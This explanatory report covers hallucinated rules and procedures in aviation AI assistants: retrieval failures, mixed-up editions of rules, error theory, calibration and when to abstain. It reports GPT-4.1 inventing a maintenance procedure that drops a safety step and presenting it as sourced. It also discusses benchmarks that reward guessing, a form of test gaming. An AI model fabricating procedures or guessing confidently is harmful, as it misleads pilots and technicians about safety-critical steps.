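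Cosine similarity can miss exact references such as "91.151", so some systems add a keyword search. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes one such system for EASA's drone rules. Each search produces a ranked list, and a chunk's score is the sum of 1/(60 + its rank) over the lists it appears in. A chunk that comes first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, roughly twice the score of a chunk that comes first in one list and is missing from the other.

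### What retrieval adds

A document library can be updated without retraining the model, and it can hold documents that were never in any training data. AviationGPT lets users upload their own files and ask about them, which would suit private documents such as an airline's fuel policy.

The user also gets a source to check. If a model answers "45 minutes" from its weights alone, nobody can trace the figure to a particular document. With retrieval, the software can display the passage beside the answer, so a student can read the sentence about night flights.

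Retrieval often improves accuracy too. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025), a model with 14 billion weights scored 36% without retrieval and 59% with it. The experts who marked AviationLLM also gave higher scores to the versions with retrieval. In the radio study, the search found the right material more than 95% of the time at its best settings, so much of the remaining error probably arose when the model read the passages. Wang and colleagues report no test of AviationGPT's answers from its library.

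### A rule cut in two

Splitting documents into chunks of a fixed length can cut a rule in two. The American fuel rule for visual flight, 14 CFR 91.151, is about 110 words long, or roughly 150 tokens, and would fit easily into one of AviationGPT's chunks. But if the regulations are split into 500-token chunks that don't overlap, there is about a 30% chance (150 ÷ 500) that a cut falls inside the rule.

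If the text is split just after the daytime figure, one chunk ends with the rule that an aeroplane needs enough fuel to reach its destination and then, by day, to fly for another 30 minutes. The next chunk starts with the 45 minutes required at night, followed by the rotorcraft rule and then flight plans. Both chunks are mostly about other subjects, which moves their vectors away from that of a question about fuel, so which chunk ranks higher is partly luck.

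If the search returns only the first chunk, the model will probably answer "30 minutes" and cite 91.151. The citation is genuine, but the figure is wrong for a pilot leaving after dark. If the search returns only the second chunk, the model receives "45 minutes" without the word "aeroplane", directly before a rule about rotorcraft. It could then tell a helicopter pilot that the required reserve is 45 minutes, when it is 20.

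Overlapping the chunks helps. If each chunk repeats the previous chunk's last 150 tokens, some chunk will always contain the whole of 91.151, but the system has to store about 40% more chunks. Very short chunks make the problem worse. The radio study found that chunks under 300 characters lost necessary context, and 91.151 is more than 600 characters long.

Developers can also split documents at legal boundaries. Immordino and colleagues did this by hand, with one chunk for each article and each guidance entry. *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) describes software that splits a regulation by its numbered paragraphs and then fetches the other paragraphs they refer to, but it reports tests on only one UN vehicle regulation. Fetching the references matters because a complete section may depend on another. For example, "night" is defined in 14 CFR 1.1, so a reader cannot tell from 91.151 alone when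 the 45-minute reserve starts to apply.

Immordino and colleagues observed that when their drone assistant's search was weak or the relevant text was split across several chunks, its answers were plausible but often omitted conditions, exceptions or numerical thresholds. They do not report how often this happened.

### The right subject in the wrong document

Cosine similarity measures how similar two texts are in subject. The formula has no term for date, legal force or type of aircraft, so a search of a library with several versions of a rule can return the wrong one with a high score.

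The British fuel reserve for helicopters shows how this could happen. Suppose a library holds the superseded rule and the current guidance, which both give 20 minutes, and the current binding rule, which gives no number. If someone asks how many minutes of reserve fuel a helicopter must carry on a private visual flight, the binding rule may well rank last in the search results.

A model that relies on the old rule will cite a superseded edition, while one that relies on the guidance may present an accepted way of complying as a legal requirement. Both would answer "20 minutes", so a test that marked only the number would miss the error, and so would a pilot who used the answer to load fuel. Where the number has changed between editions, relying on the old rule could leave the aircraft short of fuel.

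A developer can reduce these errors by labelling each chunk with its dates and legal status and excluding superseded texts before the search begins. But deleting every old edition is not always right, because an investigator examining a British helicopter flight from August 2025 needs the rule that applied then.

Aircraft handbooks need similar labels. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, lists a handbook for the Cessna 172S with a particular set of avionics and the GFC 700 autopilot. An aircraft with a different autopilot needs a different handbook. Both handbooks would describe an autopilot fault in similar language, so their vectors might be almost identical even where the switches or circuit breakers differ. The search program can exclude the wrong handbook only if someone has recorded exactly which aircraft the pilot is flying.

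### Missed pages and answers from memory

Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, measured how often a search finds the right page of an aircraft manual. They encoded each page of the 961-page Cessna 172 maintenance manual as an image, which preserves diagrams and tables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 questions with reference answers from the manual, and two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians checked them.

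| Type of question | Right page ranked first | Right page in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagram | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| Caution or safety note | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Specification | 77.5% | 100% |
| All 400 | 69.0% | 93.4% |

The system passed the top five pages to GPT-4.1, which wrote the answer. For about one procedure question in twenty, those five pages did not include the one needed to answer it.

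One of these questions was how to remove a VHF radio antenna. The instructions are on page 337, but the search returned five other pages, including page 338, which has only a diagram. GPT-4.1 invented a procedure from the pictures, and its first step was to disconnect the cable. In the manual, the technician first turns off the aircraft's master switch, a step the model left out, then undoes four screws and pulls the antenna away to reach the cable. The false procedure opened with "Based on the provided figures and diagrams", which made it look sourced.

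*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) distinguishes searches that return only loosely related text from those that miss the information needed for the answer. The antenna question is an example of the second kind, since the search found a page on the right component. This error is probably more dangerous than retrieving a page about the landing gear, which the model could more easily recognize as irrelevant and which would give the technician an obvious reason to doubt the answer.

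The search may do worse with real users. Claude wrote the questions from the manual and probably reused some of its terms, whereas a technician may type "washer" for a part that the manufacturer calls a "spacer". In a very small test by Immordino and colleagues, the search ranked the right chunk first every time when the question used the source's own terms, but only 75% of the time when it used synonyms and 75% when it used a different framing. The paper gives five questions for each style of wording, but 75% is only possible with a multiple of four. If there were four, the search missed one question in each of the two reworded styles. The right chunk ranked fifth for the missed question with synonyms and outside the top ten for the one with a different framing.

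Ha and colleagues also compared 100 of GPT-4.1's answers with the reference answers and reported an average similarity of 87.2%. This score measures how closely the words of the two answers correspond in meaning, not whether the answer is correct. One answer gave the correct tightening torque for a fitting, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, but scored only 86.6%. An answer with "350" in place of "450" would probably score about the same because nearly all its words would be unchanged, but it could lead a technician to leave the fitting loose.

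A model can also answer from its general knowledge even when the aircraft's manual is in the library. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Study*, put pilots in a flight simulator with Claude 3 Opus and a library that included the manuals for their aircraft, a Beech G36. In one scenario with hot, high conditions, the correct takeoff setting in the handbook was flaps up, but Claude gave a different setting. Arnold and colleagues attribute the error to the fact that most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly down. They do not report which passages the search returned, so it is unclear whether the search missed the right page or the model failed to use it.

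Immordino and colleagues instructed their model to use only the supplied passages and to state what information was missing. Its answers still omitted some conditions and exceptions.

### Citations that do not support the answer

An assistant can retrieve the right passage and still give an answer that the passage doesn't support. Immordino and colleagues checked each sentence of their assistant's answers against the retrieved text and the citations. When the search had worked perfectly, only half of the answers were fully supported, and only half used the chunk that contained the answer. The percentages suggest that there were only four such questions, too few to estimate a general rate.

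*A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test from Turkish Aerospace Industries. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 1,132 fictional requirements for aircraft software, with links showing which requirement derives from which. They put 296 questions to five retrieval systems, three times each, and compared the requirements cited in each answer with an answer key. In a system that follows the links to find more material, only 48% or 49% of the citations matched the key, depending on the encoder. Some of the other citations may have been merely unnecessary, so this does not mean that half the answers were false. But someone checking these answers would have to open about two requirements for each relevant one.

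Ordinary retrieval also did much worse when an answer needed several linked passages. Akarsu and colleagues scored citations from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that an answer cited every relevant requirement and no others. Ordinary retrieval scored 0.76 when the answer needed one link and 0.71 when it needed two, but only 0.09 when it needed three or more. Pilots also ask questions that depend on several passages. To work out how many gallons to load for a flight that lands around dusk, a model might need the reserve in 91.151, the definition of night in 14 CFR 1.1 and the fuel consumption table in the aircraft's handbook.

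Checking whether citations support answers is slow, so researchers often use another language model to do it. Akarsu and colleagues found that these AI judges can be very inconsistent. When GPT-5.4 judged 300 answers twice on the same day, its verdicts matched on 88% of them. When it judged identical material eleven weeks later, only 56% of its verdicts matched the earlier ones. For GPT-4.1, agreement over the same interval was about 50%, no better than chance. A published percentage of "supported" answers is therefore weak evidence if it relies on one AI judge and people haven't checked a sample.

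### Virtual Co-Pilot, LeRAAT and a knowledge graph

The systems described so far need a typed question. In an emergency, a pilot may not know what to ask, and one flying alone has nobody to look up the checklist. In *Virtual Co-Pilot*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore combined the pilot's instruction with live readings from the cockpit instruments. A model that handles images as well as text used these inputs to identify the situation and find the applicable procedure. In a preliminary case study, it analysed the situation correctly 90.5% of the time and successfully retrieved the procedure information 86.5% of the time.

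At a retrieval rate of 86.5%, the Virtual Co-Pilot would fail to retrieve the right information about once in every seven attempts. That would be useful in a tool that suggests pages for a second pilot to check, but the Virtual Co-Pilot is meant for single-pilot cockpits. The figure also covers only retrieval, so it does not measure how often the model would misstate a procedure it had found.

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, goes beyond finding procedures to giving pilots advice. It connects GPT-4o to a flight simulator. The system starts when the pilot asks a question or the aircraft issues a master warning or caution. It collects the flight data and warning messages, retrieves the ten closest chunks from the aircraft's manuals, and adds the runways and weather at nearby airports. GPT-4o uses this to write a short recommendation.

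Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in a simulated Airbus A320neo. In one scenario, fuel was draining unevenly from the wing tanks on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. LeRAAT identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather, and LeRAAT advised the crew to land because more systems might fail if they stayed in the air.

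All three pilots valued the system's suggestions of where to divert. Those who followed them resolved the situation faster, although Schlichting and colleagues caution that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. They report no error rate for the retrieved passages or the recommendations, and three pilots in two scenarios would be too few to establish one. The system also lacked NOTAMs, so it could have recommended an airport where a runway had closed that morning.

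Advice like this is harder to check than a fuel rule. The recommendation to land at Seattle drew on live data, the manual and a judgment about what might fail next, so there may be no single passage a pilot could read to confirm it. Even if there is one, the pilot may not have time to read it. The Cessna manual system took about 17 seconds to search and answer on a modest processor, which is acceptable in a hangar but too long on final approach. Stanford University (2026) reports that a later retrieval assistant, running on an iPad, has flown in a Learjet 25 in a test pilot school project.

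A knowledge graph is a database of things, such as aircraft, airlines and accidents, and the labelled links between them. It lets a system search for exact relationships instead of similar text. In *Building Trust in the Skies*, Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) built one at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University from 68,681 American accident records from 1990 to 2025. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, the database returns the matching records, and the model writes an answer from them.

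The paper claims better accuracy than a language model alone and names three things to evaluate: the structure of the graph, the validity of the queries and the support for the final answers. It gives no scores for any of them, nor the number of test questions. In its demonstration, a user asked for two accidents involving Boeing flights at Los Angeles. The query specified the right airport and manufacturer, and the database returned two records. The search had apparently worked, but the records did not include the manufacturer and had no location filled in, so the model failed at the last step and replied that it could not show any such accidents.

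This graph contains accidents, so it cannot answer a question about fuel reserves. A graph of regulations could link 91.151 to the definition of night, to the separate rule for instrument flight and to any edition it replaced. Akarsu and colleagues' results suggest that such links would help only somewhat. On questions requiring three or more links, their best system with access to a graph scored 0.22, compared with 0.09 for ordinary retrieval. With a larger encoder, the scores were 0.25 and 0.20, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Following the links also brought in about seven irrelevant requirements for every relevant one.

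## What counts as a hallucinated rule or procedure, and why models produce them

The definition of a hallucination needs to separate invented answers about aviation rules and procedures from outdated ones, because developers would have to fix different things. When GPT-4.1 lacked the manual page on removing an antenna, it made up the steps. A model that quotes Britain's old helicopter rule as current law is also wrong, but its words come from a real regulation.

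### Truth and support

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model relies on. Researchers often test only for falsehood or only for lack of support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Wang and colleagues, who built AviationGPT, describe it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source".

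A model's answer can be true even when the source it cites doesn't support it. Suppose a pilot asks about the night fuel reserve for an aeroplane, the search finds only a page about switching on runway lights by radio, and the model cites that page for a 45-minute requirement. The figure is true, but the page doesn't support it. An answer can also be supported but false, as when a handbook misprints a speed and the model copies it accurately. Anyone checking an aviation model therefore has to mark each statement separately for truth and for support.

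Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the world. If a student pastes in 14 CFR 91.151, which requires a 45-minute fuel reserve for an aeroplane at night, and the model still answers 30 minutes, the error is intrinsic.

The definition covers only what a model presents as fact. If an instructor asks for an examination question on fuel reserves with one right option and three wrong ones, the wrong options are not hallucinations, because the model does not present them as fact.

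### Errors that resemble hallucinations

If a document library still holds the old British rule, a model that reports it accurately will misstate today's law, and the remedy is to replace the file. This error is better recorded as an outdated answer than as a hallucination, because the rule was once true and the model reported its source correctly. The distinction is harder to make when a model answers from its weights alone, because readers can't tell whether it learned the old edition or simply produced a likely number. The error then has to count as a hallucination, since there is no document to explain it.

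Official texts can contain faults too. The wording of 91.151 is the law, so a model that reports it accurately is right about what the law requires, even if the FAA chose a poor number. A handbook, however, describes an aircraft, and the description can be wrong. If a handbook misprints the best glide speed as 65 knots, a model that says "the aircraft glides best at 65 knots" is wrong, though it could correctly say "the handbook gives a glide speed of 65 knots." The manufacturer has to correct the misprint, but Kalai and colleagues would still count the model's false statement as an error, since they judge only truth. They list copying from faulty training text among the causes of error.

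A model can also correctly answer a different question from the one the pilot meant. A pilot about to leave after dark might ask "What reserve do I need?" and read that an aeroplane needs 30 minutes by day, which is true but useless for a night flight. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory because the prompt lacks necessary information, here the time of departure. Stating the conditions is still worthwhile, because the words "by day" give the pilot a chance to notice the mismatch.

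An answer that leaves something out is only an omission if the rest is still true. "By day, an aeroplane needs 30 minutes" omits the night figure but is true, whereas "An aeroplane needs 30 minutes" is false as a general rule because it drops the condition "by day". Leaving something out of a procedure more often makes the answer false, because a list of steps implies that it is complete. The antenna instructions that began with the cable would have been wrong for leaving out the master switch, even if every step they included had come from the manual.

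### Wrong answers to the fuel question

The same question about fuel reserves can produce all the main kinds of hallucinated rule:

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented section number | "14 CFR 91.152 requires 45 minutes for an aeroplane at night." | The figure is right, but the section does not exist. |
| Real section, wrong figure | "14 CFR 91.151 requires 30 minutes for an aeroplane at night." | The section requires 45. |
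| Wrong aircraft category | "Your helicopter needs 30 minutes under American rules." | That is the daytime figure for aeroplanes. Helicopters need 20. |
| Wrong country | "In Canada, a gyroplane needs 20 minutes." | That is the American figure. Canada requires 30. |
| Dropped condition | "Under American rules, an aeroplane on a visual flight needs 30 minutes." | This is true only by day. |
| Advice stated as law | "British law requires 20 minutes for a private helicopter flight." | The figure is in guidance, and the binding rule gives no number. |
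| General good sense in place of the handbook | "Six gallons will cover your 45-minute reserve." | This assumes eight gallons an hour, but the pilot's aircraft burns 12. |

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A pilot who looks up 91.152 will find nothing, because the numbering jumps from 91.151 to 91.153. The wrong figure for night takes slightly more work to catch, because the section is real and the pilot has to read as far as the second number. A pilot checking in a hurry could miss the errors in the helicopter answer and the one with the dropped condition, because "30 minutes" does appear in 91.151 and may be taken as confirmation.

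The error in the last row can be found only by checking the aircraft's handbook, not the regulations. The answer uses the right rule and a plausible fuel consumption for a small aeroplane, but this aircraft would burn six gallons in only 30 minutes, so the pilot needs nine. In an emergency procedure, the same kind of error replaces a step specific to one aircraft with advice that suits most aircraft. Claude's wrong flap setting for the Beech G36 was an example, if the researchers' explanation is right.

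### Hard cases

#### A rewritten taxi instruction

MITRE keeps a database of radio conversations between pilots and controllers, transcribed by software that makes many mistakes. Wang and colleagues used one message to show that AviationGPT could clean up the transcripts, prompting it to correct any grammar errors. In the message, a ground controller tells Delta 2501 to make "that left turn on foxtrot", a taxiway, and ends with "hold short of ramp three make the right". AviationGPT rewrote the ending as an instruction to hold short of Ramp 3, followed by a new sentence, "Then, make a right turn."

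Turning "twenty five oh one" into "2501" doesn't change the meaning. "Then" adds an order of events that isn't in the transcript. The controller may have meant a right turn that would keep the aircraft clear of the ramp, or may have gone on to say something the software missed. The new sentence could also suggest that the crew may continue after stopping, although an instruction to hold short normally means waiting for further permission. A smaller change at the start, from "that left turn" to "a left turn", loses the suggestion that the crew and controller had already discussed the turn.

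Nobody can tell whether the new version is true without the recording, but it is unsupported because the source gives no reason to prefer this reading. The added "Then" is therefore a hallucination even if it matches what the controller meant. A faithful correction would have added punctuation and left "make the right" alone, or flagged it as unclear. Wang and colleagues present the example as a success, and it does read better. But in a research database, an analyst studying taxi errors could find a clear instruction where the transcript had an ambiguous one.

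#### False but safer

The statement "An aeroplane needs 45 minutes of reserve fuel by day" is false under American law, so it is a hallucination, even though a pilot who believes it will carry more fuel than the rule requires. "I would carry 45 minutes even by day" is not false, because it is advice rather than a claim about what the rule requires.

How much harm a false statement does is a separate question from how false it is. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) points out that overstating a lift's capacity on a sign is worse than making a small mistake about it when helping a student. In a small aeroplane burning eight gallons an hour, the extra 15 minutes of fuel comes to two gallons, or about 12 pounds. That rarely matters, but carrying more fuel isn't always safer. On a short runway on a hot day,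 a much larger surplus could make the take-off more dangerous. A student who repeats the error in an examination will also lose the mark.

#### A lucky guess

A model with no stable knowledge of a rule may answer 30 minutes on one attempt and 45 on the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this confabulation, meaning that a model answers without enough knowledge, so its replies are arbitrary or contradict one another. If the question is about an aeroplane at night, 45 is correct, and it counts as a hallucination only if the model cites a source that doesn't support it. But the correct reply is no more reliable than the wrong one, and a test that asks each question once would give it full credit.

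### Rare facts and the statistical argument

Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, argue in a 2025 paper that next-word training would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. They prove this by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of recognising them.

Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones, as common as they are in the training text, and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take this quiz because it assigns a probability to every answer. Count an answer as "judged true" if its probability is above $1/K$, where $K$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The theorem is then

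$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}-\frac{k}{K}-\delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's own answers that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of the quiz it misjudges, and $k$ is the largest number of valid answers to any question, counting "I don't know" as valid. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers above the threshold and their share of the training text.

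The proof covers two kinds of quiz mistake. If the model labels a false answer true, it writes that answer with a probability above $1/K$. False answers make up half of the quiz, so this mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the quiz. If the model labels a true answer false, it has given that answer very little probability. A well-calibrated model gives the low-probability answers the right total probability as a group, so any probability missing from the true ones must have gone to false ones.

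A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A perfectly calibrated model that misjudged 10% of the quiz would get at least 0.20 − 2/364, or about 19%, of its birthday answers wrong.

Good calibration therefore causes errors here. Next-word training pushes a model towards calibration, because if the model's probabilities were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would improve its predictions. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid every error, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

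A further theorem estimates how many errors to expect for facts with no pattern behind them. It uses the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the data. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation would be something new. With at least 99% probability,

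$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. The correction terms lower that figure. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.9% with a billion training examples and 7.7% with a million. The *Nature* version cites later experiments that largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

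Many aviation facts appear in few places, such as an airline's fuel policy quoted in one accident report, or the position of a circuit breaker given in a handbook that few websites copy. By contrast, many textbooks repeat the American fuel reserve rule for night flights.

The singleton theorem is also a poor guide to fuel reserves because it requires many plausible wrong answers. If the only plausible reserves are 20, 30, 45 and 60 minutes, there are three wrong answers, so $K$ is 3 and the term $2/K$ is 0.67, larger than almost any singleton rate. The guaranteed minimum error rate then falls below zero, so the theorem can't be used to predict how often a model will get the fuel rule wrong.

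### Rules that differ by one number

Kalai and colleagues have another result that fits near-duplicate rules better. If a question has exactly one right answer among $C$ options and the model cannot decline,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt},$$

where opt is the lowest quiz error that any setting of the model's weights could achieve. It is high when the model is unable to represent the difference between two questions.

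One example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. The correct completion of "She lost it and was completely out of" is "her mind", and the correct completion of "He lost it and was completely out of" is "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same predictions for each. Averaged over the two prompts, it must be wrong at least half the time.

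A trigram model would have the same trouble with "By day, an aeroplane needs a reserve of" and "At night, an aeroplane needs a reserve of". Current models read the whole question, so they can use the word "night". But that one word still has to outweigh the rest of the sentence, which matches the daytime rule, and the theorem does not show how reliably it does. The American and Canadian rules are harder to tell apart. A model that has learned to treat them as the same will answer correctly except when the question is about a gyroplane. Fine-tuning on similar facts can add to the confusion.

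Invented section numbers need a different explanation, because widely quoted sections such as 91.151 are not rare facts. Kalai and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar puzzle about false references, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. They suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. The same probably applies to regulations. A database of section numbers either contains 91.152 or doesn't, but a language model gives that number some probability because it resembles the numbers around it.

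### Old editions and the habit of answering

These theorems assume that the training text has no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real text to make more mistakes. Superseded rules are an obvious cause. Suppose that nine in ten web pages about British helicopter reserves date from before October 2025 and say that the 20-minute figure is in binding law. A model that predicts this text well will give the old position a probability of about 90%. Training it on more text with the same mixture would only reinforce the old position.

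Later training can make a model more likely to answer when it should not. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who select models by benchmark scores favour those that guess.

Aviation training data can also be slanted toward questions that have definite answers. Some of AviationGPT's training questions came from FAA websites, where the agency tends to publish questions it can answer. If someone asks how many minutes of reserve fuel the binding British rule requires for a private helicopter flight, the correct reply is that the rule gives no number. Training on thousands of questions with definite answers gives a model few examples of that kind of reply.

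### Objections to the theory

Much of the mathematics assumes that facts are arbitrary. The singleton theorem assumes that the answer to each question is random and independent of the others, which is roughly true of birthdays. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which makes the related assumption that unseen statements are all about equally likely to be true. One version of that theorem also gives no guarantee once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

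Flight rules are not arbitrary in this sense. Regulators copy one another, and the fuel reserve required at night is unlikely to be shorter than the one required by day. A model can therefore guess an unfamiliar rule much more accurately than a birthday, so the theorem may overstate the number of errors. The remaining errors would be concentrated in exceptions to these patterns.

Evidence also suggests that guessing under uncertainty explains only some hallucinations. *HACK* (2025) found that when models hallucinated despite having the right answer stored, they did so with high certainty in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of wrong answers that have a high probability and keep the same meaning across repeated attempts. A pilot who asks the same question three times and reads "30 minutes" each time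 has therefore not confirmed the figure. Penalising guesses would do little to reduce such errors unless it also made the model less certain of its wrong answers.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better benchmarks cannot remove the cause of hallucination. On this view, a language model cannot detect that it lacks grounds for a statement, so "I don't know" is just another phrase it learns to produce in certain contexts. The results in *HACK* count against the strong form of this claim. Correct answers were more likely than hallucinations to exceed any given level of certainty, so certainty gives some indication of whether an answer is right. But the certainty levels of correct answers and hallucinations overlapped heavily, so a developer who relied on certainty alone would let some false rules through and block some true ones.

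The theory also names two causes without measuring how much each contributes. A model may be unable to recall a fact, or its training may have rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to recall an answer in both cases, but an honest reply would be different. The distinction matters because a document library can supply a missing rule, but a model trained to answer regardless may still do so when the search finds nothing.

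Kalai and colleagues do not claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their minimum error rates apply to models straight after pretraining. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *why language models hallucinate*, points out that a model can abstain. The 2025 paper gives the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to all others. A program that held only 91.151 could give the American fuel reserves without inventing one, but it would decline nearly everything else a pilot might ask.

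### The claim that aviation models hallucinate 15–25% of the time

Iyengar and colleagues, who built the accident knowledge graph at Embry-Riddle, write that even fine-tuned specialist models have "hallucination rates between 15-25%" on technical queries, and that these models invent regulations and aircraft limitations. They did not measure the rate themselves. They write that "studies" demonstrate it but cite only one article, attributed to James Miller and Ying Zhao in *Safety Science* in 2024.

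Searches by title, DOI and article number did not find that article. They covered only part of the literature, so it may exist, but for now the figure can't be traced to any evidence. Iyengar and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that Microsoft and Google AI tools helped with parts of the text or code and that they reviewed everything, but this does not establish where the reference came from.

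Even if "15–25%" had a genuine source, it would be hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with five factual claims in each, and 20 of the 500 claims are false. The error rate per claim is 4%. The error rate per answer is 20% if each false claim is in a different answer, but 4% if they are all in the same four answers. Researchers also need to state whether they count outdated answers and dropped conditions, since one marker might count them and another ignore them.

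Error rates depend just as much on the choice of questions. On SimpleQA, a general test of 4,326 short factual questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 28% wrongly and Grok 4 about 47%, judging by scores that Kalai and colleagues published in 2026. Many of those questions are obscure, so the same models would probably do far better on the American night fuel reserve and could do worse on one airline's private fuel policy. The tests of AviationLLM and the drone assistant do not establish how often models get aviation rules wrong, because they produced only average marks or used very few questions.

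## Confidence, and when a system should decline to answer

A model that may have a rule wrong can decline to answer or reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. To decide when to abstain, a system needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and its developer has to judge how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Stated and measured confidence

A model's stated confidence is what it writes about its own certainty, as in "I am sure the night reserve is 45 minutes". The model generates the words "I am sure" just as it generates the rest of the sentence. Measured confidence comes from how the model behaves, such as the probability it assigned to "45" or the share of repeated answers that gave 45. The two can differ. For example, a model may write "I am sure" in all ten attempts at a question but answer 45 in only six of them.

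Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) gives the formula for a common measure, expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert.$$

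The $n$ answers are sorted into groups by confidence. Group $b$ has $n_b$ answers, with accuracy $\text{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_b$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about flight rules. It is 95% confident in 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, and all of it comes from overconfidence in the first group.

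A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help identify its wrong answers. A model that gets 83% of questions right and reports 83% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### When an answer is worth giving

Let $b$ be the benefit of a right answer, $c$ the cost of a wrong one and $p$ the chance of being right, and count declining as zero. On average, answering is worth

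$$pb-(1-p)c.$$

This is positive when $p(b+c)>c$, so the system should answer only if

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a wrong answer costs nine times what a right one gains, the threshold is $9b/10b$, or 90%.

The same question can have different thresholds in different settings. If a student asks about fuel reserves and a textbook or instructor is likely to correct a mistake, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good, which puts the threshold at 50%. If a pilot asks for a glide speed after an engine failure, a wrong answer might do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, which puts the threshold at 99%. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer the student and decline to answer the pilot. These ratios of harm to benefit are illustrative.

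Declining can also have its own value, $d$, which changes the threshold to $(c+d)/(b+c)$. If declining sends the pilot straight to an open handbook, $d$ is positive and the threshold rises. If the handbook is out of reach and any delay is dangerous, $d$ is negative. With $c$ at $99b$ and $d$ at $-10b$, the threshold falls from 99% to 89%, so high stakes don't always justify declining more often.

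### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The penalty $c$ for a wrong answer is then zero, and so is the confidence threshold for answering. Any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average.

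Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A small GPT-5 model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini was more accurate by two percentage points. But if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the GPT-5 model −4.

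Some exams for people have long penalised errors, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising language models' errors too, and stating the penalty in the question. To set a confidence threshold $t$, a test gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%.

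The Pre-Flight aviation test gives no credit for declining to answer. The best model tested scored 82.7%, or 248 correct answers out of 300. The table compares that result with a hypothetical one in which the same model declines 60 questions, including 23 it would have answered correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
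| Answers everything | 248 | 52 | 0 | 248 | 196 | 92 | −220 |
| Declines 60 (invented) | 225 | 15 | 60 | 225 | 210 | 180 | 90 |

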